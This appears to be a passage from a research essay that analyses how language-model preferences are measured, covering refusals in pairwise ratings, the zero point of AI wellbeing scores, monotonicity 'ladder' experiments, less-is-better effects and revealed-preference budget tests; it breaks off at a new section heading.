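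In this example, every free-form rating is 1.5 times the structured one, so the tasks keep their relative positions. Less randomness in the model's answers would be enough to explain that. If the ratio varied from task to task, reasoning would have changed what the model prefers and not only how reliably it chooses. Comparing the ratios would be more informative than comparing the sizes of the ratings.

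The dependence on format undermines the use of any one set of ratings as exact quantities to add. The researcher concludes that it also undermines the claim that language models have consistent preferences resembling human ones, but that seems too strong. People's choices also change with how a question presents the options, as the students' choices about gains and losses did. And a model whose ratings keep their signs across formats has kept much of its ranking relative to doing nothing.

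*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found similarly mixed results. In certain models, stated preferences correlated well with behavior, although the strength of the correlation varied between conditions. Models' answers to questionnaires about their own welfare, which covered topics such as purpose in life and self-acceptance, were generally inconsistent across reworded prompts.

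#### What refusals do to the ratings

GPT-5 mini and Haiku often refused to choose between disliked tasks when they could answer freely. This left few usable comparisons among the lowest-rated tasks, so their ratings were very uncertain. The structured format solves this problem by preventing refusals, but the model must then rank options it would never accept.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* instead counts each unusable answer as half a vote for each option. Suppose a model is asked to choose between two tasks 20 times, and it refuses 12 times, picks the first task 6 times and picks the second twice. Dropping the refusals gives the first task 75% of the votes, while splitting them gives it 60%. If refusals are most common among the harmful tasks, splitting them will bring those tasks' ratings closer together. So the lower end of GPT-5 mini's curve could become steeper or flatter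 depending only on how a researcher counts unusable answers.

Haiku's free-form answers also show that it sometimes recognised the test. In one case it declined both of two harmful tasks, described them as requests designed to test whether it would cooperate, and denied having hidden preferences between bad options. The researcher picked this example deliberately and did not measure how often such answers occurred, but it shows that forcing an answer can hide a refusal. If a model rates one harmful task −7 and another −5, the difference may only reflect how it answers when it can't decline, rather than how much it dislikes each task, and adding the ratings together doesn't remove this problem.

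### Finding a zero point

Setting "Do nothing" to zero is a convention, and Haiku's results show that it can conflict with how the model values sequences. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* makes the more ambitious claim that a zero point separates experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad for it. The paper calls this functional wellbeing and takes no position on whether models are conscious.

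Ren and colleagues' main data come from choices between past experiences, not future tasks. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, they placed two conversation transcripts in a model's context, labelled as if the model had been the assistant in both. They then asked the model which experience had made it "more happy / less sad" and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They did this for text, images and audio clips across 56 models and fitted Thurstonian ratings to the answers.

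The *AI Wellbeing* project page lists average scores for 18 kinds of interaction. Some of them are:

| Kind of interaction | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Handling nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| A user attempting a jailbreak (getting round the model's safety training) | −1.63 |

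The choice of zero does not affect the order of the list, only which items count as positive or negative. If the true zero were 0.4 lower, five of the ten negative kinds of interaction would become positive, including tedious tasks. The AI Wellbeing Index also depends on the zero, because it ranks models by the share of interactions that are not confidently negative. *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter summary of the paper, reports that Grok 4.2 has the highest wellbeing of the leading models and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest, and that smaller models generally score above larger ones from the same family. A model could move up or down this ranking because its zero moved, even if it still ranked experiences in the same order.

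#### Using bundles

Ren and colleagues also had models compare bundles of options. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, the results suggest that the models' preferences are cardinal, meaning that both the order of the ratings and the sizes of the differences between them carry information.

Choices between bundles can show how far apart options are in value. A ranking of four single options doesn't determine whether the first and last together beat the middle two. That depends on whether the gap between the first and second is larger than the gap between the third and fourth. If ratings fitted to single choices predict many of these bundle choices, the gaps between ratings must reflect more than the order of the options.

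Comparisons with bundles can also locate a zero, provided that values are additive. Let θ be an experience's rating and z the unknown zero on the same scale, so that the experience is worth θ − z. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, then:

θ(a∧b) − z = (θ(a) − z) + (θ(b) − z)

Solving for z gives:

z = θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(a∧b)

Suppose being thanked has a rating of 3, writing code a rating of 2, and the two together a rating of 4. The zero is then 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. Adding writing code to being thanked raises the rating from 3 to 4, so writing code must be worth 1. The zero is therefore 1 below writing code's own rating of 2.

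With only one bundle, this calculation assumes additivity, because some value of z will always satisfy the equation. Several bundles can test additivity, because they should all give the same z. Suppose being insulted has a rating of 0, and being thanked and insulted together has a rating of 2. Then z = 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, the same zero as before. The bundle of code and insults should then have a rating of 1, and any other result would count against additivity. Ten experiences form 45 pairs, which give 45 estimates of z. If the estimates differ by more than noise can explain, no single value of z fits the model's choices.

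Yet even perfect agreement leaves one possibility open. Suppose that a second experience always takes 1 off a bundle's value, whatever it is:

| Bundle | Rating if values add up | Rating if a second experience costs 1 | Zero calculated from the second rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks and code | 4 | 3 | 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 |
| Thanks and insults | 2 | 1 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |
| Code and insults | 1 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 |

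All three estimates agree, but the zero has moved from 1 to 2, so writing code, which was worth 1, now appears neutral. A fixed penalty for combining experiences produces exactly the same ratings as a higher zero, so we can't tell the two apart from the bundles. Larger bundles don't help if each additional experience adds the same penalty.

The resulting error can be large. In the illustrative numbers for Haiku, the poem is rated 2, the creature 1 and the two together −1, so the formula puts the zero at 2 + 1 − (−1) = 4. Each task then counts as bad, and doing nothing counts as even worse, because the model prefers either task to it. But doing nothing should be about as close to neutral as an option can get. Anyone who calculated a zero from such sequences alone would conclude that the model dislikes nearly everything it chooses to do.

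Any zero point that *AI Wellbeing* draws from bundles assumes that a bundle's value is the sum of its parts' values. Agreement among bundles can support that assumption, but it can't rule out that combining lowers every bundle's value by the same fixed amount. Checking for that requires a method that doesn't use bundles. Order also matters for experiences, though it may not for tasks on a list. A formula that adds two ratings gives the same value to an insult followed by an apology as to an apology followed by an insult, even though the two experiences differ.

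#### Whether other measures agree on the zero

*AI Wellbeing* includes measures that could provide such a check. In one, Ren and colleagues asked models after an experience to rate their happiness from 1 to 7. This scale has its own neutral point at 4, labelled "neither happy nor unhappy". In another, they told models that they could end a conversation at any time by calling a function, and recorded how often the models did so.

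Across 42 models, self-reported ratings from 1 to 7 had an average correlation of 0.47 with the ratings from pairwise choices, and the two agreed more closely in larger and more capable models. This correlation doesn't show whether the two measures have the same zero point, because adding a constant to either one would move its zero without changing the correlation. Comparing the zeros requires finding the pairwise rating at which self-reports cross 4, the midpoint of their scale, and checking whether it matches the zero calculated from bundles.

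Models' use of the stop button does not clearly show where the neutral point is. Models ended conversations with low pairwise ratings more often, but staying in a slightly unpleasant conversation can be worthwhile if a user needs help. The rating at which a model usually leaves may therefore be well below the rating at which an experience becomes bad for it.

### Ratings of what?

Iwan Williams, the philosopher who wrote *Do bots feel bad?* with support from a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, accepts that the models' reported preferences are reasonably coherent. His objection is that this coherence does not show that the ratings measure anything like pleasure or pain. He distinguishes three other things they might measure:

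- preferences, which can guide choices without any state that works like feeling good or bad
- judgements about what is valuable or appropriate
- the feelings of a character that the model is playing

The question "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" assumes that the model can be happy or sad, and Williams suggests that this assumption alone could prompt the model to play a character that has these feelings.

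He raises similar doubts about the stop button. The link between low ratings and ended conversations was much stronger in some models than in others. Also, if training has taught a model which topics are inappropriate, that judgement could cause it both to end a conversation and to report that the conversation made it sad.

Williams adds that Ren and colleagues did not test whether good experiences lead models to seek more of the same, but an experiment of theirs that he describes in his appendix partly tests this. They let models choose repeatedly among four doors that led to images, one of which they had optimised to be as attractive to the model as possible. The models came to choose the door leading to that image. Williams discounts the result because the doors delivered images and did not change the model's internal state directly. The models were clearly seeking something, though, and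 his objection is only about what it was.

The internal evidence is also incomplete. Ren and colleagues trained a simple linear predictor on the internal activity of twelve open-weight models. It predicted the pairwise choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for ratings fitted to the choices themselves, so the activity contains information about the ratings. Williams points out that Ren and colleagues did not alter that activity to see whether the choices changed. He says Gilg and colleagues later did this for choices between tasks. Changing the activity along one direction shifted the choices of Gemma-3-27B in the expected way, but not those of the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

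Most of this criticism doesn't affect the question of consistency. A model's choices between bundles can agree or conflict with its choices between single experiences, whether the ratings reflect pleasure, policy or a character's tastes. A character can have additive preferences too. In the terms Williams borrows from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, the ratings may reflect preferences without generating them, and an axiom about choices requires only that they reflect them.

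The criticism does affect the zero point. Adding an experience at the additive zero leaves a bundle's value unchanged. Calling that experience "neither pleasant nor unpleasant" is a stronger claim, because a model that only judged how appropriate each conversation was could have the same kind of zero. If every bundle in *AI Wellbeing* gave the same estimate of the zero, that would be good evidence of additive preferences, but it would not settle Williams's question.

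*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) takes a more favourable view of this research. It argues that functional welfare already exists in language models, that researchers can study it well, and that it matters for safety because repeated rejection of a model's work lowers its functional welfare and predicts how the model then acts. This last claim is relevant to Williams's complaint that the ratings may have no distinctive effect on behaviour. It would not establish a zero point, since rises and falls in a state can predict behaviour even if no one knows where good ends and bad begins.

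## Does a model choose an option more often when the option is improved?

A test of monotonicity needs no zero point. It needs only an option, an improved version of it, and something else to compare them both with. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a large test of this kind. They were looking for cycles of the form:

A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A⁺

Suppose A⁺ has more of whatever makes A valuable, and B is an unrelated alternative. A model's choices form a cycle if it picks A⁺ over A, A over B, and B over A⁺.

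Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome on Mazeika and colleagues' list. The original and these six versions form a ladder. For example, one original outcome is "A human is happy for ten minutes". Its weakest version is ten minutes of a faint flicker of contentment. Its strongest is ten minutes of happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt, with involuntary laughter, tears or smiling.

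Some outcomes could not be turned into ladders. Ajayi and colleagues left out sums of money, which vary only in quantity, and policies that either pass or don't. They also left out outcomes with no agreed direction of improvement, such as growth in the number of Hindus.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways. A ladder survived if GPT-5.5:

- picked the higher grade in at least 95% of direct comparisons
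- put all seven grades in exactly the intended order when it saw them together
- did not clearly find that most of the steps changed something besides the intended property

The 100 ladders that passed all three checks went into the experiment. The last check was lenient, since only 9 of the 146 ladders had all six steps confirmed as clean and another 115 stayed in with inconclusive results. This leniency is a limited problem because the cycle requires only that the model prefer A⁺ to A, for whatever reason.

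Ajayi and colleagues compared every grade with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, using the question from *Utility Engineering*. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. For each ladder and unrelated outcome, the share of answers favouring the ladder outcome forms a curve over the seven grades, so the 100 ladders give 3,000 curves per model. If improving an outcome never makes a model less likely to choose it, none of the curves should fall.

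Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning. On average, the models picked the higher grade in 97.3% of direct comparisons, but only 59.5% of their curves never fell. The share of curves that never fell ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which had only undergone pre-training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The table shows the six models tested both ways and lists the result without reasoning first.

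| Model | Direct comparisons answered correctly | Ladders with no wrong answer | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% → 98.5% | 24% → 64% | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% → 99.2% | 56% → 79% | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% → 99.4% | 70% → 85% | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
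| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% → 98.2% | 74% → 72% | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97.7% → 94.2% | 47% → 20% | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% → 97.5% | 63% → 49% | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% is partly due to what each figure counts. The first is a share of single answers, while the second is a share of whole curves, and a curve fails if it falls even once. It is fairer to compare the second figure with the share of ladders on which a model made no mistake in 42 direct comparisons. Across the 15 configurations with data, that share averages 54%, and 63% of the curves never fall. So models are not generally better at keeping a whole ladder in order when they compare its grades directly. The clearest exception is GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which ranked 70% of the ladders perfectly, although only 41.3% of its curves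 never fell.

Many falls also don't complete a cycle. If a model picks one grade over the alternative 90% of the time and the next grade 80% of the time, it still prefers both grades to the alternative. A cycle requires the rate to drop from above 50% to below 50%. The share of curves with a cycle could therefore be much lower than the 40% that contain a fall.

### Can noise explain the falls?

Suppose that a model's true rate of choosing the outcome is the same at all seven grades. An experimenter can only estimate these rates. If no two estimates are equal, they can come in 5,040 orders, and only one of those orders never falls as the outcome improves. The model would therefore almost always fail a test that requires the estimates never to fall, even though it never becomes less likely to choose a better outcome.

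Some estimates will be equal, and Ajayi and colleagues count ties as passes, but this doesn't help much. With 20 independent answers per grade, a model that picks the ladder outcome 50% of the time at every grade has about a 1 in 560 chance of producing a curve that never falls. Even if the model picks it 99% of the time, the chance is only about 31%, because one stray answer at any grade after the first usually makes the curve fall.

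The estimated rate can also fall when the true rate rises. If the true rate rises from 50% at one grade to 55% at the next, the second estimate will be lower than the first about a third of the time.

These calculations assume that the 20 answers are independent, which they probably were not. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) to zero, so repeated prompts should mostly get the same answer. If they always did, a model could choose an outcome only 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, and equal preferences would produce a flat curve, which would pass. They say that most shares were close to 0% or 100%. Random variation between repetitions therefore can't easily explain a fall from one extreme to the other.

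But repeating the questions doesn't control for the wording, which changes from grade to grade. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the happiness option over saving one alligator from death less often at the fourth grade of the happiness ladder than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. The first drop occurs where the text switches from Opus 4.6's detailed descriptions to the short original sentence, so the model may have responded to the change in style as well as to the happiness.

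Language models can be quite sensitive to such changes. When *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 dilemmas into English, the models' choice rates moved by 20 percentage points on average, and between two and six of the choices flipped. Translation is a bigger change than adding a sentence in the same language, but shifts much smaller than 20 points would be enough to put neighbouring grades in the wrong order.

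#### Measures of the overall trend

Ajayi and colleagues knew that a strict rule might be too brittle and added three other measures.

The first measure is how closely a curve matches the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls. The average fit, R², was 0.932, where 1 is perfect. Curves made of seven random values would average at most about 0.53, so the models' curves are much more orderly than noise. But a steadily falling curve also scores 1, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model prefers the better grades.

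The second test, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks whether the ladder outcome wins more often as its grade increases. 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But the test assumes that the 20 answers are independent, which they probably were not, so some of these trends may not be reliable.

The third measure is a prediction test. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 210 pairs of grade and alternative. They fitted the rest with a logistic formula:

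P(ladder outcome) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β(t − 4) + γ))

Here t is the grade from 1 to 7, β is the effect of going up one grade, and γ adjusts for how hard the alternative is to beat. They then scored the formula's predictions on the pairs they had set aside. The score, AUC, is the chance that a trial in which the model picked the ladder outcome gets a higher predicted probability than one in which it picked the alternative.

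The average score was 0.918. The grades were then shuffled 200 times, and the formula refitted each time, to test how much the score depended on them. The average with shuffled grades was 0.664. After a correction for multiple tests, the real grades scored higher than the shuffled ones in 95.1% of the combinations of model and ladder.

The grades clearly influence the models' choices. Ajayi and colleagues also take the result as evidence that their strict rule isn't too strict, but this doesn't follow. A model whose true rates always rise would also pass the prediction test, but it would fail the strict rule if its answers were noisy. The formula allows only a steady rise or a steady fall, and it predicts the choices well.

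Two further measures in their appendix address noise more directly. One counts a fall only when the 95% confidence intervals of neighbouring grades do not overlap. With 20 answers per grade, a drop from 16 choices to 7 would count, but a drop to 8 would not. This is better evidence that a particular fall is real, provided the answers are independent.

The other simulates new answers from the observed rates and checks how often the simulated curve never falls. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that a result below half points to a real violation. But if the observed curve were flat at 50%, which is not a violation, only about 1 in 560 simulated curves would never fall.

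A better check would be to simulate a consistent model, as Chawla and colleagues did when they tested for a single ranking. A researcher could fit each model's choices with curves that never fall, simulate answers from those curves, and count how many simulated curves fall by chance. If the real curves fall much more often, noise alone does not explain the falls. Rewording the ladders and running them again would then show which falls come from the wording.

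#### Falls that cluster by topic

Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas falls are more common in some topics than in others. Without reasoning, 38% of the curves about personal freedom never fell, compared with 68% of those about life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39% and 89%.

This is weak evidence against noise, because random answers matter most when two options are close in value for a model, and that could happen more often in some topics than in others. The categories are also small, with three ladders about personal freedom, four about life and species, and only one about religion, another topic with low scores.

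In close calls, the model may also have no preference between the ladder outcome and the alternative. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and a musician may still be torn after the law firm offers another $500 a year. If they had to answer on the spot, they might pick law before the raise and music after it without preferring music to the better-paid job. A language model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express this indecision. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids the difficulty by directly comparing two investments when one has both a higher expected return and a lower risk. Its monotonicity axiom requires a model to favour the better investment, but allows it to pick the worse one occasionally.

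### High scores for ignoring the improvement

The strict rule can also be too easy to pass, because it accepts a flat curve. A model that always picks the alternative gets a perfect score. So does a model that always answers "A", since it picks the ladder outcome exactly half the time at every grade.

A model can score highly on this test even if its curves are flat. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most curves that never fell but the fewest with a significant upward trend, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. Opus's choices may depend much more on which alternative it is offered than on the grade. A model can consistently prefer a saved life to any amount of brief happiness, but the resulting curve passes easily because it stays at zero and so never falls. GLM-4.5 Base had the opposite pattern, as only 10.1% of its curves never fell but 87.4% had a significant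 upward trend.

The scores don't show whether larger models are more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results do not support Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence emerges with scale. That conclusion is reasonable, but position bias and flat curves could raise the scores of some small models. Ajayi and colleagues also note that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

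A fairer score would leave out the curves on which a model always makes the same choice. Researchers could also use alternatives that beat the lower grades and lose to the higher ones, because a fall in the curve would then be more likely to complete a cycle.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall for all three GPT-5.4 models, by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard version. Nano with reasoning did better than the standard version without reasoning. The gains were smaller for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by 8.8 points. The older models that Liu and colleagues tested often became less transitive when they reasoned step by step, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

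Fewer careless answers could explain much of Nano's gain. Reasoning also raised the share of ladders that Nano ranked without a mistake, from 24% to 64%, and those rankings didn't involve a fixed alternative.

However, some of the gain may come from flatter curves. For every GPT-5.4 model, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend. The prediction test gives less clear evidence. With reasoning, Nano's score rose from 0.854 to 0.943, and its score with shuffled grades rose from 0.615 to 0.679. Knowing the real grade improved the prediction by 0.24 without reasoning and by 0.26 with it. Most of the increase in Nano's score seems to come from choices that were easier to predict from the alternative, but the grade mattered at least as much with reasoning as without it. This comparison is approximate because scores near 1 have less room to rise.

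### A stronger property is not an added component

The ladders test monotonicity but have little to do with compound options. Going from mild to strong happiness intensifies one property of one outcome without giving anyone a second thing.

A researcher could test independence by asking a model to choose between ten minutes of happiness and saving an alligator, then asking again with "and a library opens" added to both options. They could test conjunctive expansibility by rewording the original options so that each rules out the other, as in "a human is happy for ten minutes and the alligator is not saved". Ajayi and colleagues ran neither test, so a model could get a perfect score on theirs and still violate both axioms.

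A model may satisfy monotonicity for one kind of improvement but not the other. For example, it may always prefer a more intense happiness but still prefer one good thing on its own to the same thing with a minor extra, as people sometimes do.

### When adding something good lowers the value

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students how much they would pay for a set of dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, but nine of these 16 extra pieces were broken. Some students saw only one set, and others saw both.

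In a similar study, 69 students priced ice cream from two vendors, one serving 7 ounces in an overfilled 5-ounce cup and the other serving 8 ounces in an underfilled 10-ounce cup.

| Option | Average price when judged alone | Average price when judged together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| The same 24, 7 more intact and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 7 ounces of ice cream in a small cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
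| 8 ounces of ice cream in a large cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |

In both studies, students who saw only the worse option offered more than students who saw only the better one, while students who saw both offered more for the better one. A later paper, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, reports a mostly successful replication.

Hsee argues that people rely on whatever is easy to judge. Few people know what 24 or 31 intact pieces are worth, but they can easily see that nine broken pieces are bad. When the two sets are side by side, people can also see that the larger one contains everything in the smaller one and more.

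Hsee points out that the students who saw one set did not know about the other. Nobody knowingly preferred the smaller set, so the result does not strictly violate the rule that people should prefer the better option. He also doubts that judging options together is always the better method. People who buy an overfilled ice cream usually eat it without a larger cup next to it, so the separate judgments may predict their enjoyment better.

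The effect also appears when people spend their own money. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, List (2002) auctioned two bundles of baseball cards at a sports card market. One bundle had ten cards, and the other had the same ten plus three in poor condition. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?* (Alevy, List and Adamowicz, 2010) reports that List found the same reversal, though it was weaker among professional dealers.

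A repeat of the auction at a show in Orlando did not display the cards' professional quality ratings. The ten cards had a book value of about $15, and adding the three poor cards raised the total to about $18 but lowered the average from $1.50 to $1.38. Ordinary visitors who saw only one bundle still bid significantly more for the ten cards than for the thirteen, while those who saw both bid more for the thirteen.

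A buyer might reasonably take a few poor cards as a sign that the others are worse than they look. This can't fully explain List's original result, because an independent company had rated his cards and bidders could see the ratings. Bidders still offered more for the thirteen cards when they saw them next to the smaller bundle than when they saw them alone.

### Do language models show the same effect?

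As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a version of the dinnerware or baseball card experiment on a language model. The closest result is from another Hsee study, in which students rated a friend who gave a $45 scarf as more generous than one who gave a $55 coat. The scarf was near the top of the price range for scarves, and the coat was near the bottom of the range for coats.

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) ran this study on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model gave the scarf an average of 5.97 and the coat 3.99, compared with 5.63 and 5.00 for Hsee's students. The model's gap was about three times as large as the students', and its standardised effect was 13 times as large, mostly because its answers hardly varied. The study does not test monotonicity, because a coat is not a scarf with something added. The model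 is also old and may have learned Hsee's result from its training text.

Newer evidence suggests that language models judge outcomes differently when they can compare them. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models including GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 gave emotional ratings to gains and losses of different sizes. The ratings rose steeply with size and then levelled off when each prompt contained one outcome, but rose almost in a straight line when one prompt contained them all. A model that barely distinguishes large amounts when it sees them separately could easily give more weight to a few broken saucers than to some extra cups, though the experiment did not test this.

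Models can also reverse a ranking when they are asked for a price instead of a choice. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher selling price on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same reversal in people decades ago. This reversal differs from the less-is-better effect because Hsee asked for a price in both conditions and changed only whether people saw one option or two.

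The ladder experiment lies between Hsee's two conditions. A model sees both grades when it compares them directly, but when it compares each grade with an alligator, it sees only one at a time and has to judge how good that grade is without the others for reference. The difficulty that misled Hsee's students could therefore cause some of the falls.

A researcher could test this by having a model choose between a fixed alternative, such as a lamp, and each of three dinnerware sets:

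1. 24 intact pieces
2. the same 24 and 7 more intact pieces
3. the same 31 and 9 broken pieces

If the model picks the first set over the lamp but the lamp over the second set, something about longer options makes it less likely to choose them, as Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings of two tasks in a row also suggested. If only the third set loses to the lamp, the broken pieces are the reason. The researcher should then offer the first and third sets side by side. A model that prefers the first may count broken crockery as a nuisance, which would be reasonable. But if it prefers the third, its choices form the cycle that Ajayi and colleagues were looking for, this time with components that were actually added.

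## Are models consistent when goods are combined with other goods, prices or chances?

Economists usually use budgets instead of pairwise choices to study preferences over combinations of goods. The chooser gets some money, buys a bundle of goods, and repeats this at different prices. Each round shows how the chooser ranks the purchased bundle against every other bundle the money could have bought.

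Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes in each of two rounds.

| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | What the shopper buys | Cost of the other round's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 80 |

In round 1 the shopper could have bought the round 2 bundle with 20 points to spare, so the purchase reveals a preference for the round 1 bundle. In round 2 the shopper reveals the opposite preference. No ranking that places more food above less is consistent with both purchases.

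These purchases break the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let p·x be the cost of bundle x at prices p. A shopper who buys x₁ at prices p₁ ranks it at least as high as x₂ if x₂ cost no more, so that p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁. Such rankings can also form a chain through other bundles. GARP requires that:

if the purchases rank x₁ at least as high as x₂, directly or through a chain, then p₂·x₁ ≥ p₂·x₂

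In other words, the shopper must never buy x₂ when x₁ is available for less.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains it, meaning that each bundle the shopper bought has the highest value of all those within the budget. A well-behaved function has no jumps, rises with the amount of each good, and is concave, so an extra unit of a good never adds more value than the unit before it.

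The critical cost efficiency index measures how far a set of purchases is from satisfying GARP. Researchers multiply every budget by a fraction e when working out what else the shopper could have bought, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. The shopper above scores 0.8, because the two purchases contradict each other until the budgets shrink from 100 points to 80. An index of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

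The index is lenient because it counts only the smaller waste in each contradiction. If one of the two bundles had cost 95 points in the other round instead of 80, the shopper would have scored 0.95. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, adds that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. He proves that this has zero probability when an experimenter draws the prices at random and the chooser spends the whole budget.

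### Tests with budgets

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* used GARP to test GPT-3.5, now an old model. The model divided 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds, and completed the full set of rounds 100 times for each of four pairs of goods. In the United States, 347 people also did the experiment. The table gives average efficiency indices.

| The two goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way | GPT-3.5, choosing from a list |
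| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and money in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for someone else | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the main version, between 81% and 95% of the sets of purchases fully satisfied GARP. The test was hard enough to catch careless choices, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who bought at random violated it.

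But GPT-3.5 became much less consistent when the researchers changed how they stated the prices. The main version gave the number of units one point would buy, and the other gave the number of points one unit would cost. People's consistency also fell, but not as much. If a model confuses the two, it will mistake the expensive good for the cheap one and make the same mistake as the shopper in the example. This may have happened when GPT-3.5 divided money between itself and someone else, since it tended to buy more of whichever was more expensive. With the other pairs of goods, it responded to prices weakly or hardly at all.

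The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "equal split" when a prompt was unfamiliar. That can't fully explain its GARP violations, because a shopper who always spends 50 points on each good, or always buys equal amounts of each, never violates GARP. The model must have departed from such a rule or switched between rules.

The good results are also less convincing, because a model can earn a perfect index by following a fixed rule, such as splitting its points equally, without weighing one good against another. But GPT-3.5 doesn't seem to have split its points equally in the main version. The utility function that the researchers fitted to its food choices implies that it would spend about two-thirds of its points on meat when meat cost half as much as tomatoes.

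A test with only two goods is also relatively easy. If no two purchases contradict each other directly, there can't be a longer cycle either, so it is a weak test of transitivity. Andrews, who proposes training models with penalties for breaking such axioms, expects richer settings to be more demanding.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, built each option from answers to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each answer was a number from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose one of 100 sets of answers. Seror restricted the sets as prices restrict a shopper, but allowed negative prices because the best answer to a moral question need not be the highest number.

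A model passed at the 5% level if it was more consistent than 95% of simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven of 39 models passed, while about two would be expected to pass by luck. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The other 32 did not necessarily choose at random, because each list was a random selection of answers and could leave out the ones a consistent model would have picked.

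The wording of the prompt can also affect consistency. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed when the prompt gave it an age, a gender or a level of education. But Andrews reports a 2025 study by Wen in which models satisfied GARP much less often when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly describes models as rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

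### Why passing says nothing about additivity

Two shoppers can both satisfy GARP and have an index of 1 even if only one of them values a bundle as the sum of its parts. Suppose each has 100 points. The first buys left and right shoes separately, and a left shoe is worth nothing without a right one. When a left shoe costs 1 point and a right shoe costs 3, this shopper buys 25 of each, and does the same when the prices swap. The second chooses between two identical brands of milk and always buys the cheaper one. The value of a bundle of milk is the sum of its parts.

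GARP also doesn't compare choices between single goods with choices between bundles, so a chooser can pass the test and still violate independence and composition, as the shoe buyer does.

The utility function fitted to GPT-3.5's purchases can't settle the matter either. For the food and sharing choices, it was:

U(x, y) = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the amounts of the two goods, and α is the weight on x. When ρ is 1, the goods are perfect substitutes, like the two brands of milk. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, they approach perfect complements, like the shoes. GPT-3.5's ρ was about 0.5 for both kinds of choice, which makes its preferences additive in the square roots of the amounts. The fit would have looked additive for almost any purchases, because every version of this function except the limit of perfect complements is additive on some scale when the shopper buys some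 of each good.

### Choosing courses for students

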